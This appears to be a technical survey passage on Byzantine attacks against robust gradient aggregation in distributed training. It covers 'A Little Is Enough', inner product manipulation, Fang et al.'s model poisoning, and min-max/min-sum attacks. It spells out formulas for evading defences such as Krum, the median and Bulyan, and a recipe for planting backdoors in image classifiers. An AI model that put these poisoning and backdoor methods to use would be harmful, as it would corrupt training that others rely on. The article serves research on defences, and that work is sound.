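which gives z < 1.36. This is only a rough guide, because the coordinates of real gradients are not independent. In Baruch and colleagues' MNIST experiment, Krum selected the malicious vector at z = 1.5.

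If an attacker estimates the mean from the gradients of k Byzantine workers, the estimation error adds about dσ²/k to each squared distance between the malicious vector and an honest gradient. A single copy of the malicious vector is then selected if z² is below 1 − 1/k. With three workers, z can be as high as about 0.8. With one, the malicious vector cannot be selected, because an estimate from one gradient is as noisy as any honest gradient.

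### How far can the malicious value lie from the mean?

Baruch and colleagues reasoned that an attacker facing the median or the trimmed mean should control the median of each coordinate. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine and all send the same value. They need 26 values for a majority, so at least two honest values must lie further out than the malicious one. The malicious values then fill the middle of the sorted list, and the median is the value they share. The trimmed mean with f = 24 gives the same result because it keeps only the two middle values. Özfatura and colleagues call the honest workers further out "supporters" because they help the malicious value look central.

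In general the attacker needs s supporters, where

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If honest values follow a normal distribution, one can look up the z at which about s of them should lie further out. The first preprint took the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s) / n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With n = 50 and s = 2 the right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, so z is 1.75.

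This counts all 50 workers as possible supporters, although only the 26 honest ones can be. The version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to a conference later in 2019 corrects the error. A referee's report restates its condition with

(n − f − s) / (n − f)

on the right-hand side, and later papers, among them *FedGraM* (2025) and those by Xu and by Özfatura and their colleagues, attribute this form, or an equivalent one, to the paper. It gives 24/26, or about 0.923, and z is then 1.43.

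At z = 1.75, only one of the 26 honest values lies beyond the malicious value on average, and two or more do so in just 28% of coordinates. At z = 1.43 the average is two, but about 40% of coordinates still have fewer than two. So even the corrected formula does not give the high probability of controlling the median claimed in the preprint. This shortfall has a limited effect, because when too few honest values lie beyond the malicious one, the median falls on an honest value just inside it, which is still far from the mean with 24 Byzantine workers.

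The formula fits the paper's experiments much less well. They used 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, so s is 14 and the corrected threshold is Φ(z) < 25/39, or z = 0.36. The preprint's version gives z = 0.60. But Baruch and colleagues attacked the MNIST model with z = 1.5. Only two or three honest values per coordinate would be further from the mean in that direction, so the malicious value cannot be the median.

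The attack still works because the malicious values move the median even when none of them is the median. The median of the 39 honest values alone is the 20th from the bottom. With 12 low values added, the median is the 26th of 51, which is the 14th-lowest honest value and lies about 0.4σ below the mean. The result is the same whether the malicious values are 0.5σ, 1.5σ or a million σ below the mean, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side.

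A trimmed mean can be biased in the same way. Baruch and colleagues tested the version that Bulyan uses in its second stage, which averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. In the MNIST setting, if honest values follow a normal distribution, malicious values 1.5σ below their mean lie at the edge of the range that this rule keeps. Even if the rule discards all 12 malicious values, the average of the 27 honest values it keeps is about 0.26σ too low, because the malicious values have lowered the median and the rule therefore discards more high honest values than low ones.

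The threshold is therefore the largest shift the attacker can expect to cause in the median, and sending a more distant value does not reduce this shift. For large n, the threshold depends almost entirely on the Byzantine share, and is about 0.97σ if 40% of workers are Byzantine, 0.14σ at 10% and only 0.013σ at 1%. Krum has no comparable protection because, under the simple calculation above, it can select the malicious vector even if only one worker sends it, however many workers are honest.

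Bulyan was meant to be the strictest of these rules, but its first stage makes the second easier to attack. In the version that Baruch and colleagues used, the first stage selects n − 2f gradients, or 27 of the 51. If all 12 malicious gradients are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%. The threshold for the second stage is then about 1.1, three times the threshold for all 51 workers.

Later researchers often chose z by trial instead of using the formula. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the calculated value was ineffective in its simulations of federated learning among organisations, and uses a z slightly above 1 instead. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) sets the strength of the attack through an extensive search over possible values. Two papers that report results against "A Little Is Enough" may therefore have tested attacks of quite different strength.

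### How much damage it did

Baruch and colleagues trained two image classifiers from scratch. The MNIST model had one hidden layer and about 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 model was a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million. They used 51 workers because that is the minimum Bulyan requires when 12 are Byzantine.

They first measured how much error training can absorb, by shifting every worker's parameters by z standard deviations and taking a plain average. The figures are the best test accuracy at any point in the run:

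| Shift (z) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset, so a shift of half a standard deviation kept the CIFAR-10 model from learning most of what it otherwise could. The MNIST model lost less accuracy. Baruch and colleagues say this is because MNIST is an easier task, on which the workers' gradients soon align in the right direction, so σ is smaller and a shift of 1σ changes the gradient less.

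In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 20% of the workers were Byzantine and z was 1. The accuracy losses in the next table are relative to 59.6%. The shifts come from a simple calculation, not measurements, for ten Byzantine workers out of 51, assuming that honest values are normally distributed and that all ten malicious gradients pass Bulyan's first stage.

| Rule | Calculated shift of the output | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
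|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | 20% |

The ranking by shift matches the ranking by damage. Krum's result is also almost the same as the 20.9% that the model reached when every worker shifted its parameters by 1σ. This would happen if Krum selected the malicious vector at nearly every step and the 41 honest workers contributed almost nothing.

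On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5, the order was the same, with Krum doing worst, followed by Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the plain average.

On CIFAR-10, Krum's accuracy fell by 33% when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Bulyan and the trimmed mean lost less accuracy at that level, but 10% caused a major loss under all three rules. The abstract of the conference version by Baruch and colleagues also covers CIFAR-100 and reports accuracy losses of 50% on all three datasets with fewer than 25% of the workers colluding.

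Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the accuracy of the trimmed mean and Krum dropped significantly after the early iterations in an MNIST test with 30% Byzantine workers and z = 1.5.

These experiments all used small models on easy datasets. The original CIFAR-10 network reached only 59.6% accuracy without any attack, far below what good networks achieve on that dataset, and one referee called the experiments oversimplified. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how much accuracy a large modern model would lose.

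### Planting a backdoor

An attacker who wants a backdoor searches the same range, μ[k] ± z · σ[k], for the point that best trains the model to produce the chosen behaviour, instead of pushing every coordinate as far as possible in one direction.

In Baruch and colleagues' version, the attacker starts at each step from the estimated average of the workers' parameters and trains a copy of the model on the backdoor examples. The loss function for this training is

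α · (backdoor loss) + (1 − α) · (distance from the average)

where α sets how much the backdoor counts. The distance term measures each coordinate's change in units of z · σ[k] and squares it, so it grows quickly outside the permitted range. Afterwards the attacker moves any parameter that is still outside back to the edge of the range, and all the Byzantine workers send the result. The experiments used 12 Byzantine workers out of 51 and a z of only 0.2.

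One set of experiments planted a backdoor to make the model misclassify a single image, and the model did so more than 95% of the time. Its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to between 54.2% and 57.9% under the robust rules.

The other set used a pattern. The attacker set the top-left five-by-five pixels of 1,000 random images to full brightness at each round and trained the copy to label all of them as class 0. The researchers then tested the pattern on different images:

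| Rule | Ordinary accuracy: MNIST | Ordinary accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success: MNIST | Backdoor success: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Plain average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

Baruch and colleagues' backdoors barely reduced accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the pattern backdoor lowered it by four to eight percentage points under the robust rules. Their abstract nevertheless describes the backdoors as not hurting accuracy. They argue that an operator training for a new task would probably not be suspicious, because nobody would know what accuracy to expect. A developer who had trained a similar model before might well notice a loss that large.

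The backdoor result is in some ways more worrying than the loss of accuracy. The changes were a fifth of a standard deviation in each coordinate, too small for any test of individual values to distinguish from noise, and the MNIST model looked normal on ordinary images.

### Why the plain average did best, and why it isn't safe

A plain average weights malicious vectors only in proportion to the number of malicious workers. If 24% of the workers shift their values by 1.5σ, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36σ. Xu and colleagues calculate that reversing a coordinate's sign requires z to be n/f times as large under plain averaging as under a median that outputs the malicious value. With f = 12 Byzantine workers out of n = 51, that factor is 4.25.

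Robust rules discard some gradients, and this attack makes them discard honest ones. In the CIFAR-10 case, the trimmed mean keeps 31 of 51 values per coordinate. The malicious values lie about 0.7σ from the displaced median, close enough that the rule usually keeps all or nearly all of them and discards about 20 honest values. This raises the malicious share from a fifth of the values to almost a third. Krum gives all of the influence to the gradient it selects. Baruch and colleagues describe this in their conference abstract as using the defences' power against them.

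But the plain average did well only because the attacker kept z small, which was necessary only to get past the robust rules. An attacker who knows the server uses a plain average can raise z. With z = 5, ten Byzantine workers out of 51 would move the average by about one standard deviation. In the backdoor experiments on MNIST, when Baruch and colleagues increased z to 1 and α to 0.5, the backdoor worked every time against the plain average, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 95.6%.

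An attacker who does not know whether the server uses a plain average or a robust rule can prepare for both. Baruch and colleagues suggest having one Byzantine worker send an extreme vector while the others stay within the noise. The extreme vector would corrupt a plain average. A robust rule would discard it but could still accept the others. Xu and colleagues describe a more precise combination called ByzMean, in which some Byzantine workers send a malicious vector and the others send whatever makes the average of all n gradients equal to it. This works against a plain average with as few as two Byzantine workers.

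Of the robust rules that they tested, Baruch and colleagues recommend the trimmed mean.

### Does the attack only break the defences' assumptions?

The proofs for Krum and its successors cover only some situations. Krum's guarantee, for example, requires the true gradient to be several times as long as the noise. One referee of Baruch and colleagues' paper, playing devil's advocate, therefore asked whether its message was a tautology: "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work". The referee thought the paper should have analysed more thoroughly what was wrong with that hypothesis. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also says that some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting.

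The objection is logically correct in that this attack does not disprove any theorem about Krum. It would be a serious criticism if the attack needed unusual conditions, such as extremely noisy data or workers with very different datasets, but Baruch and colleagues did not create such conditions. Their workers drew data from the same source, as the proofs require, and the noise was typical of ordinary training on MNIST.

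That noise far exceeds what Krum's guarantee allows. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the factor η in Blanchard and colleagues' condition is about 23.5, so the true gradient must be more than 23 times as long as the noise in one worker's gradient. In most coordinates of these models, the noise was larger than the gradient. Baruch and colleagues used batches of 83 images. Even if the noise and gradient had been equally long, each worker would have needed about 550 times as many images to meet the condition, or roughly 46,000 per step. MNIST has only 60,000 training images. An operator could not realistically have met the condition on one of the easiest datasets in machine learning, and the figures in the previous section suggest that meeting it is no more realistic for language models.

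The objection does weaken the paper's claim to defeat all existing defences. Another referee pointed out that DRACO, a 2018 method in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can correct wrong ones, assumes nothing about what the Byzantine workers send or how noisy the honest gradients are. The paper had not tested its attack against DRACO. The attack defeats a particular kind of defence that treats values near the middle as trustworthy.

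Newer guarantees based on the robustness coefficient κ* do not need the unrealistic assumption, because they hold however large the noise is. The attack does not violate them either. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a shift of 0.5σ in every coordinate makes the trimmed mean's squared bias about 0.25 times the honest variance. With ten Byzantine workers out of 51, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 10/31, or about 0.32. The model still lost 45% of its accuracy, even though the trimmed mean stayed closer to the honest average than any rule can guarantee in the worst case.

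## Why is closeness to the honest average not enough?

The distance between an aggregation rule's output and the honest average measures the size of the error but not its direction. Suppose a model has one parameter and the honest average is 0.1. Outputs of 0.3 and −0.1 are both 0.2 away. The first moves the parameter in the right direction, though three times as far as it should, while the second moves it in the wrong direction.

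With many parameters, the inner product plays the part of the sign. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

⟨a, b⟩ = a[1] · b[1] + … + a[d] · b[d]

For a small learning rate γ, a training step changes the loss by about −γ · ⟨g, output⟩, where g is the true gradient and output is the aggregation rule's result. The loss therefore falls only if the inner product is positive, which means the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees.

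### When a bound on distance stops protecting the direction

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, gave the name inner product manipulation to attacks that make this quantity negative. They argued that most existing proofs only limit the distance between the output and the honest average, and that such a limit fails to secure the direction once the gradient is small. If the output lies within a distance r of g, then

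⟨g, output⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r · ‖g‖

and the right-hand side is positive only while ‖g‖ is greater than r. Since r depends on the noise, which does not shrink along with the gradient, this condition eventually fails.

Xie and colleagues proposed a definition under which a rule tolerates Byzantine workers only if the inner product of g with the rule's expected output is never negative. This was less new than they suggested, because Blanchard and colleagues had already required a positive inner product and used the same inequality to get it. But their proof covers Krum only when the true gradient is much longer than the noise, about 59 times as long for 25 workers of which 11 are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues later proved that a slightly modified Krum has a squared bias of at most 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest variance. For the same 25 workers, their bound rules out a negative inner product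 if the honest average is at least 5.3 times as long as the typical distance between an honest gradient and that average. In noisy training, the gradient is far too short relative to the noise to meet either condition.

No rule can guarantee that its output points in the right direction at every step. Suppose two of five workers are Byzantine and the server receives −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. If the Byzantine workers sent the 1s, the honest average is −2/3, and if they sent the −1s, it is +2/3. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any output points the wrong way, or in no direction, in at least one of them. The same construction with n workers, f of them Byzantine, shows that any rule will fail on some sets of gradients unless the honest average is longer than √(f/(n − 2f)) times the honest standard deviation. This factor is the square root of the smallest possible κ*.

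### Large reversed gradients defeat the median

Xie and colleagues illustrate the attack on the median with three honest workers, who send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine workers, who send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The update has the opposite sign, so the model moves the wrong way. The server never applies −4 or −2 as the update, but including them makes the smallest honest value the median.

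Xie and colleagues' theorem generalises this example to n − 2f = 1, the largest number of Byzantine workers that a median can tolerate. If all f Byzantine values lie below every honest value, the median is the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that the expected median then points away from the true gradient if, in every coordinate k,

|g[k]| < σ / √(n − f − 1)

With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the right-hand side is 0.29σ. This is conservative for normally distributed noise, because the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average 1.67σ below their mean.

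The theorem needs a qualification. Its proof uses an inequality that holds for the spread among the values received at one step, but Xie and colleagues apply it to the spread of the distribution those values come from. Suppose each honest value is 0 with probability 99% and 10 otherwise. The theorem's condition holds with three honest workers and two Byzantine ones, but the median cannot be negative because most of the values are honest and no honest value is negative. The conclusion still holds when the noise is close to a bell curve.

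A more important restriction is that the proof sets f at its maximum, which is 48% of the workers in a group of 25. Fewer malicious workers would move the median less. In the earlier language-model example, a worker's noise is ten times as long as the true gradient. Assume for simplicity that every coordinate of the gradient is a tenth of the noise in that coordinate. With many workers and normally distributed noise, the attacker would need about 7% of the workers to reverse the median, and 1% would be far too few. The attacker would also have to know the sign of the gradient in each coordinate to place the malicious values on the opposite side.

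### Small reversed gradients defeat Krum

Krum ignores gradients that lie far from the others, so an attacker has to keep reversed gradients small. In Xie and colleagues' example for Krum, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value on its four nearest neighbours. For a malicious value, these are the two identical copies, 0 and 0.02, which give a score of 0.0244. The lowest score among the honest values is 0.0304, for 0, so Krum outputs −0.1. If the Byzantine workers had sent −4 instead, Krum would have output 0.14. The median of the original nine values is 0.02, which is far too small but has the right sign.

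The theorem for Krum again takes f at its maximum, here n − 2f = 3. All the Byzantine workers send −ε times the honest average, where ε is a positive number. Each malicious vector then has f − 1 identical copies, which account for all but two of the neighbours that Krum counts. Adding more workers in the same proportion therefore does not raise its score, while the scores of honest gradients keep growing. Xie and colleagues prove that Krum selects the malicious vector if

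n − f > 2(ε + 2)² / ε² + 2

provided that no honest gradient is further from the honest average than the length of that average, and that the malicious vector is no longer than the smallest distance between two honest gradients.

The conditions require more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1, more than 52 for ε = 0.5 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. They are sufficient but not necessary, since the nine-worker example has an ε of about 0.46 with only six honest workers.

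The proof also covers only modest noise, and Krum is easier to evade when the noise is large. By the distance calculation in the previous section, Krum will tend to select a noiseless vector if its offset from the true gradient g is shorter than the noise in one honest gradient. A reversed gradient, −εg, has an offset of (1 + ε) · ‖g‖. If the noise is ten times as long as g, an attacker who knew g could use any ε up to about 9, even with a single Byzantine worker.

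### The test on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues tried both attacks on a small image classifier trained by 25 workers, each using batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images. The Byzantine workers, 12 in the attack on the median and 11 in the attack on Krum, saw the honest gradients and sent −ε times their average. The attacks began after the model had trained normally for some time, which was 100 passes through the data in the paper's opening example.

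The median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. Training stopped making progress even when the Byzantine workers sent only zeros. Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10.

Plain averaging would have worked better against the smallest attack, ε = 0.1. With 12 Byzantine workers, the plain average is 0.47 times the honest average, so the step points in the right direction but is about half as long as it should be. The step reverses only when ε exceeds 13/12.

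Earlier tests missed these failures because they used other attacks. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers with mislabelled data. Xie and colleagues think these workers' values very likely fell on both sides of the honest ones and so left the median roughly unchanged.

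Xie and colleagues' experiment confirms the mechanism under conditions that favour the attacker. In most training runs, an intruder would not control 44% or 48% of the workers or see every honest gradient.

### Choosing the most harmful gradient by optimisation

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, used fewer Byzantine workers, 20 out of 100, and looked for the most harmful thing they could send. Let s[k] be +1 if parameter k would rise at this step without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker tries to maximise

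s[1] · (w[1] − w′[1]) + … + s[d] · (w[d] − w′[d])

where w holds the parameters that the server would compute without the attack and w′ those it computes with it. Fang and colleagues call this directed deviation. They compared it with an undirected version, which pushes the result as far as possible from w without regard to s. The table gives error rates for a simple classifier on MNIST, with an attacker who knows all the honest workers' updates:

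| Rule | No attack | Undirected | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 87% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 10% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 12% | 29% |

An attack designed purely to maximise distance did no harm to the trimmed mean or the median, which is direct evidence that distance matters less than direction for these two rules. Krum is an exception to this pattern. On MNIST, random values drawn from the honest workers' distribution had almost no effect on any of the three rules.

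The attack depends on the aggregation rule. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the Byzantine workers send values just beyond the most extreme honest one, on the side opposite to s[k]. Fang and colleagues showed that this is the best possible attack on the trimmed mean. An attacker who cannot see the honest values estimates their mean and standard deviation from the Byzantine workers' own data, then sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean. Against Krum, the attacker starts from the current model, moves every parameter by the same amount against s, and halves that amount until Krum selects the result. The other Byzantine workers send near-copies to make Krum more likely to select it.

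On MNIST with a neural network, an attacker who saw only the Byzantine workers' data raised the error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% under the median. An attacker who saw every worker's updates raised it to 23% under the trimmed mean and 32% under the median. Part of the difference arises because the attacker with partial knowledge sometimes guesses the direction s[k] wrong. Under the trimmed mean, it guessed correctly for 76% of parameters with 100 workers, and for 72% with 50 workers and the same Byzantine share. The attack on Krum also raised the simple classifier's error under Bulyan from 14% to 36%.

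An operator might not notice the attack. Fang and colleagues report that training error kept falling throughout, so no sudden rise would have prompted the operator to return to an earlier version of the model. Keeping the best model from the whole run helped little, and under Krum that model's error was still 69%.

The workers in these experiments held different kinds of data, which made the attacks easier. Each image had a 50% chance of going to the group of workers associated with its class, compared with 10% under an even split with ten classes. Error rates under attack generally rose as the data became more uneven.

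Since direction matters, a server could judge each gradient by its effect on the loss. Fang and colleagues tested this with a server that holds 100 labelled images. The server computes the aggregate with and without each worker's contribution, removes the f contributions that raise the loss most, and applies a robust rule to the rest. Against the attack on the trimmed mean, this reduced the error from 23% to 12%, the level without an attack. Against the attack on Krum, it reduced the error only from 72% to 58%.

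*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes an attack that evades a filter based on how much the loss changes when each gradient is left out. If the Byzantine workers all send enormous values, a robust rule discards them whether or not one is missing. Leaving one out then barely changes the loss, so the filter cannot distinguish it from an honest gradient. In the paper's tests, this attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. However, the collapse seems to depend on the server taking a plain average of the gradients that pass the filter. Fang and colleagues specified a robust rule for that step, which should discard enormous values.

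### The largest step a rule will accept

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main contribution was a simpler and stronger way to search for a malicious gradient. The attacker fixes a harmful direction p and looks for the largest number t for which the rule still accepts

malicious gradient = honest average + t · p

The attacker chooses among three directions by testing them on a small simulated training run. The first is the exact reverse of the honest average. The second lowers each coordinate in proportion to its standard deviation, as in "A Little Is Enough". The third moves every coordinate by the same amount against the sign of the honest average. To find t, which sets how far to move in the chosen direction, the attacker starts with a large value, reduces it until the gradient is acceptable, then adjusts it up and down in ever smaller steps. Fang and colleagues' search against Krum stopped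 at the first acceptable value, which could be well below the largest acceptable one.

Whether a malicious gradient is acceptable depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum accepts a malicious gradient only if Krum selects it. For MultiKrum, the rule must select all the malicious gradients. The median and the trimmed mean do not select whole gradients, so the attacker chooses the t that moves their output furthest from the honest average.

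An attacker who does not know the rule uses a limit based only on distances between honest gradients, since most robust rules accept a gradient that is no more unusual than the honest ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defined two such limits:

- **Min-max:** the largest distance from the malicious gradient to any honest gradient must not exceed the largest distance between two honest gradients.
- **Min-sum:** the sum of squared distances from the malicious gradient to all the honest gradients must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

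The min-sum limit allows the malicious gradient to be at most as far from the honest average as the furthest honest gradient, because a vector's sum of squared distances to a fixed set of points depends only on its distance from their average. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe min-max as the looser of the two limits, but whether it is looser depends on how the honest gradients are arranged.

In the seven-worker example, both limits let the Byzantine workers send values as low as 0.5, the lowest honest value. Krum then outputs 0.5, which has a larger error than the 0.7 produced by "A Little Is Enough" with z = 1. In a large model whose workers have independent noise of similar size, both limits allow an offset about as long as the noise in one honest gradient. If the attacker spreads this offset over the coordinates in proportion to their standard deviations, z is about 1.

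### Losses on CIFAR-10 when the attacker cannot see honest gradients

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine. The data came from the same source for every worker. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker saw only the Byzantine workers' data. The Fang and tailored attacks also used knowledge of the rule:

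| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | "A Little Is Enough" | Min-max | Min-sum | Tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

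Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a wider gap in their introduction. They give losses of 11.8 points for Fang and 30.0 for "A Little Is Enough", against 45.6 for their tailored attack and 44.5 for their attack without knowledge of the rule, and say that none of the four attacks used any knowledge of the honest updates. But their detailed results for Bulyan show that the 45.6 and 44.5 come from runs in which the attacker saw every honest gradient. Without that knowledge, the losses are 34.6 for the tailored attack and 41.1 for min-sum. The new attacks still do more damage than the old ones, but by a smaller margin.

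On CIFAR-10, much of the advantage of min-max and min-sum over "A Little Is Enough" probably comes from taking a larger step, since all three attacks pushed in the same direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set z for "A Little Is Enough" from the numbers of workers. For 10 Byzantine workers out of 50, both versions of the formula give less than 0.5, whereas Baruch and colleagues had used z = 1 on the same dataset.

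With only 5% of workers Byzantine, the tailored attack reduced Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the level of guessing. That share is far below the near-maximum f in Xie and colleagues' theorems. Fang and colleagues' attacks, in contrast, became effective only when the Byzantine share exceeded 10% to 15%.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a statistical defence, divide-and-conquer, against their own attacks, and other groups proposed further defences. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an untargeted attack based on the 2021 method failed completely against three of the newer defences. Yang, Li and colleagues then defeated all three with backdoor attacks that used a similar search under a distance limit. New attacks and defences still appear, including *XFED* and *EnCAgg* (2026).

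### How much does knowing the rule help?

Fang and colleagues' attacks could lose most or all of their effect when the attacker guessed the wrong aggregation rule. An attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, although it raised the error under the median from 13% to 20%. An attack designed for Krum raised the error of the simple MNIST classifier from 14% to 70% under Krum, but only from 12% to 15% under the trimmed mean.

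The min-max and min-sum attacks removed much of this handicap. In the CIFAR-10 table, the tailored attack beats the better of the two by 13 points against Krum, 6 against the trimmed mean and 4 against MultiKrum. It does about equally well against the median and more than 6 points worse against Bulyan. Its largest gain, 25 points, was against adaptive federated averaging, which is not in the table. That rule discards gradients that are at an unusual angle to a weighted average.

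These differences slightly understate the value of knowing the rule, because an attacker who did not know it would also not know whether to choose min-max or min-sum. Against Krum, the wrong choice reduced the attack's damage by 16 points. However, stronger attacks than the tailored ones exist. On FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by thousands of people, the tailored attack lowered MultiKrum's accuracy by 57 points and min-max lowered it by almost 80. Keeping the aggregation rule secret therefore gives a server some protection if the rule is Krum, but little that it could rely on otherwise.

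Seeing the honest gradients helped the attacker even less in most of the AlexNet runs. It added less than two points to the damage from the tailored attack for every rule in the table except Bulyan, where it added 11. Ten workers' data were evidently enough to estimate what the others would send. With a different network, VGG11, seeing the honest gradients increased the damage to Krum from 32 to 49 points.

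### Harmful steps that do not oppose the gradient

Reversing the honest average was often not the most damaging attack, although it is the most direct way to make the inner product negative. Against MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack reduced accuracy by 14 points when it pushed in exactly the reverse direction and by 37 points when it lowered each coordinate in proportion to its standard deviation. Against Krum on MNIST, exact reversal raised accuracy by almost 5 points.

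Lowering every coordinate hinders some parameters and helps others, so at a single step the push may be almost perpendicular to the gradient. The push does harm by keeping the same direction from step to step, as in "A Little Is Enough".

The same explanation fits an odd result in Fang and colleagues' comparison, where the undirected attack on Krum did slightly more harm than the directed one. That undirected attack subtracts the same amount from every parameter at every step. Their undirected attack on the trimmed mean instead takes whichever side of the honest values gives the larger error. That side probably varies from step to step, so that the errors largely cancel. A rule could therefore keep the inner product positive at every step and still let a steady sideways push move the model far off course.

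## Can a defence that remembers past steps catch the attack?

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan use only the gradients from the current step. A time-coupled attack exploits this by making small changes that push in a consistent direction and add up over many steps. A server that tracks each worker over time has more evidence, because a steady push eventually stands out from random noise.

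### Why small biases add up

Suppose an attack shifts the aggregate by 0.1σ in one coordinate at every step. The honest noise in the aggregate has a standard deviation of about 0.14σ, as in an average of 50 honest gradients. After one step, the noise hides the shift. But the total shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total noise grows only with the square root, because independent errors partly cancel. After 100 steps, the shifts add up to 10σ and the noise to about 1.4σ, and after 10,000 steps, to 1,000σ and about 14σ.

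Özfatura and colleagues tested whether this consistency is what makes "A Little Is Enough" harmful. During ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the attack's shifts at successive steps averaged 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity is high because the shift follows the standard deviations of the coordinates, which change slowly. They then reversed the shift at every second step without changing its size. The model trained normally under the trimmed mean, a defence that the ordinary attack defeats.

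On a bowl-shaped loss the drift does stop somewhere. Let μ be the curvature of the bowl, so that the gradient at a distance x from the lowest point is μx. A constant bias b pushes the model away until the gradient balances it, at x = b/μ. The loss there exceeds its minimum by

b² / (2μ)

Neither more training nor a lower learning rate reduces this excess. A lower learning rate shrinks the effects of the bias and the gradient by the same factor. The same bias causes a larger excess on a flatter bowl, where μ is smaller.

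### The lower bound for rules without worker records

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error of this kind is unavoidable for any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps. For every such method there is a bowl-shaped training problem on which

(loss reached) − (lowest possible loss) ≥ constant · (f/n) · σ² / μ

however long training lasts, provided that f is at least 4(1 + log t) after t steps. The expression has the same form as b²/(2μ) with a bias of σ√(f/n), which is the order of bias that, according to Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Byzantine workers can hide in the noise at each step.

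The proof constructs two situations that the server cannot tell apart. In this example, the model has one parameter x, and up to 60 of the 1,000 workers may be Byzantine.

In the first situation, every worker is honest and sends μx with probability 99% and μx − 10σ with probability 1%. The rare low values contain real information because they make the true gradient μx − 0.1σ, so the best model is at x = 0.1σ/μ.

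In the second situation, 940 honest workers always send μx, and the best model is at x = 0. The 60 Byzantine workers imitate the rare low values. At each step they draw a number from the same distribution as in the first, about ten on average, and that many of them send μx − 10σ.

If the server ignores who sent each value, it receives the same collection of numbers in both cases and has to produce the same model, which must be wrong in at least one of them. A model halfway between the two answers has an excess loss of 0.00125σ²/μ in each case, about a fiftieth of (f/n)σ²/μ.

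Records of what each worker sent would distinguish the two situations. In the first, all 1,000 workers send low values, each about once every hundred steps. In the second, the low values all come from the same 60 workers, each sending one about every six steps.

This theorem can still apply to a server that remembers past steps. A running average of the aggregates, for example, does not show whether the same workers sent the unusual values each time. Özfatura and colleagues note that in earlier experiments by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, momentum kept by the workers also worked better than momentum kept by the server.

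The theorem describes a worst case, and as *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) points out, such results do not mean that every memoryless algorithm fails on every problem. The theorem's condition on f requires at least 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 steps, so the proof does not cover the usual experiments, in which 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, although the attacks succeed there too.

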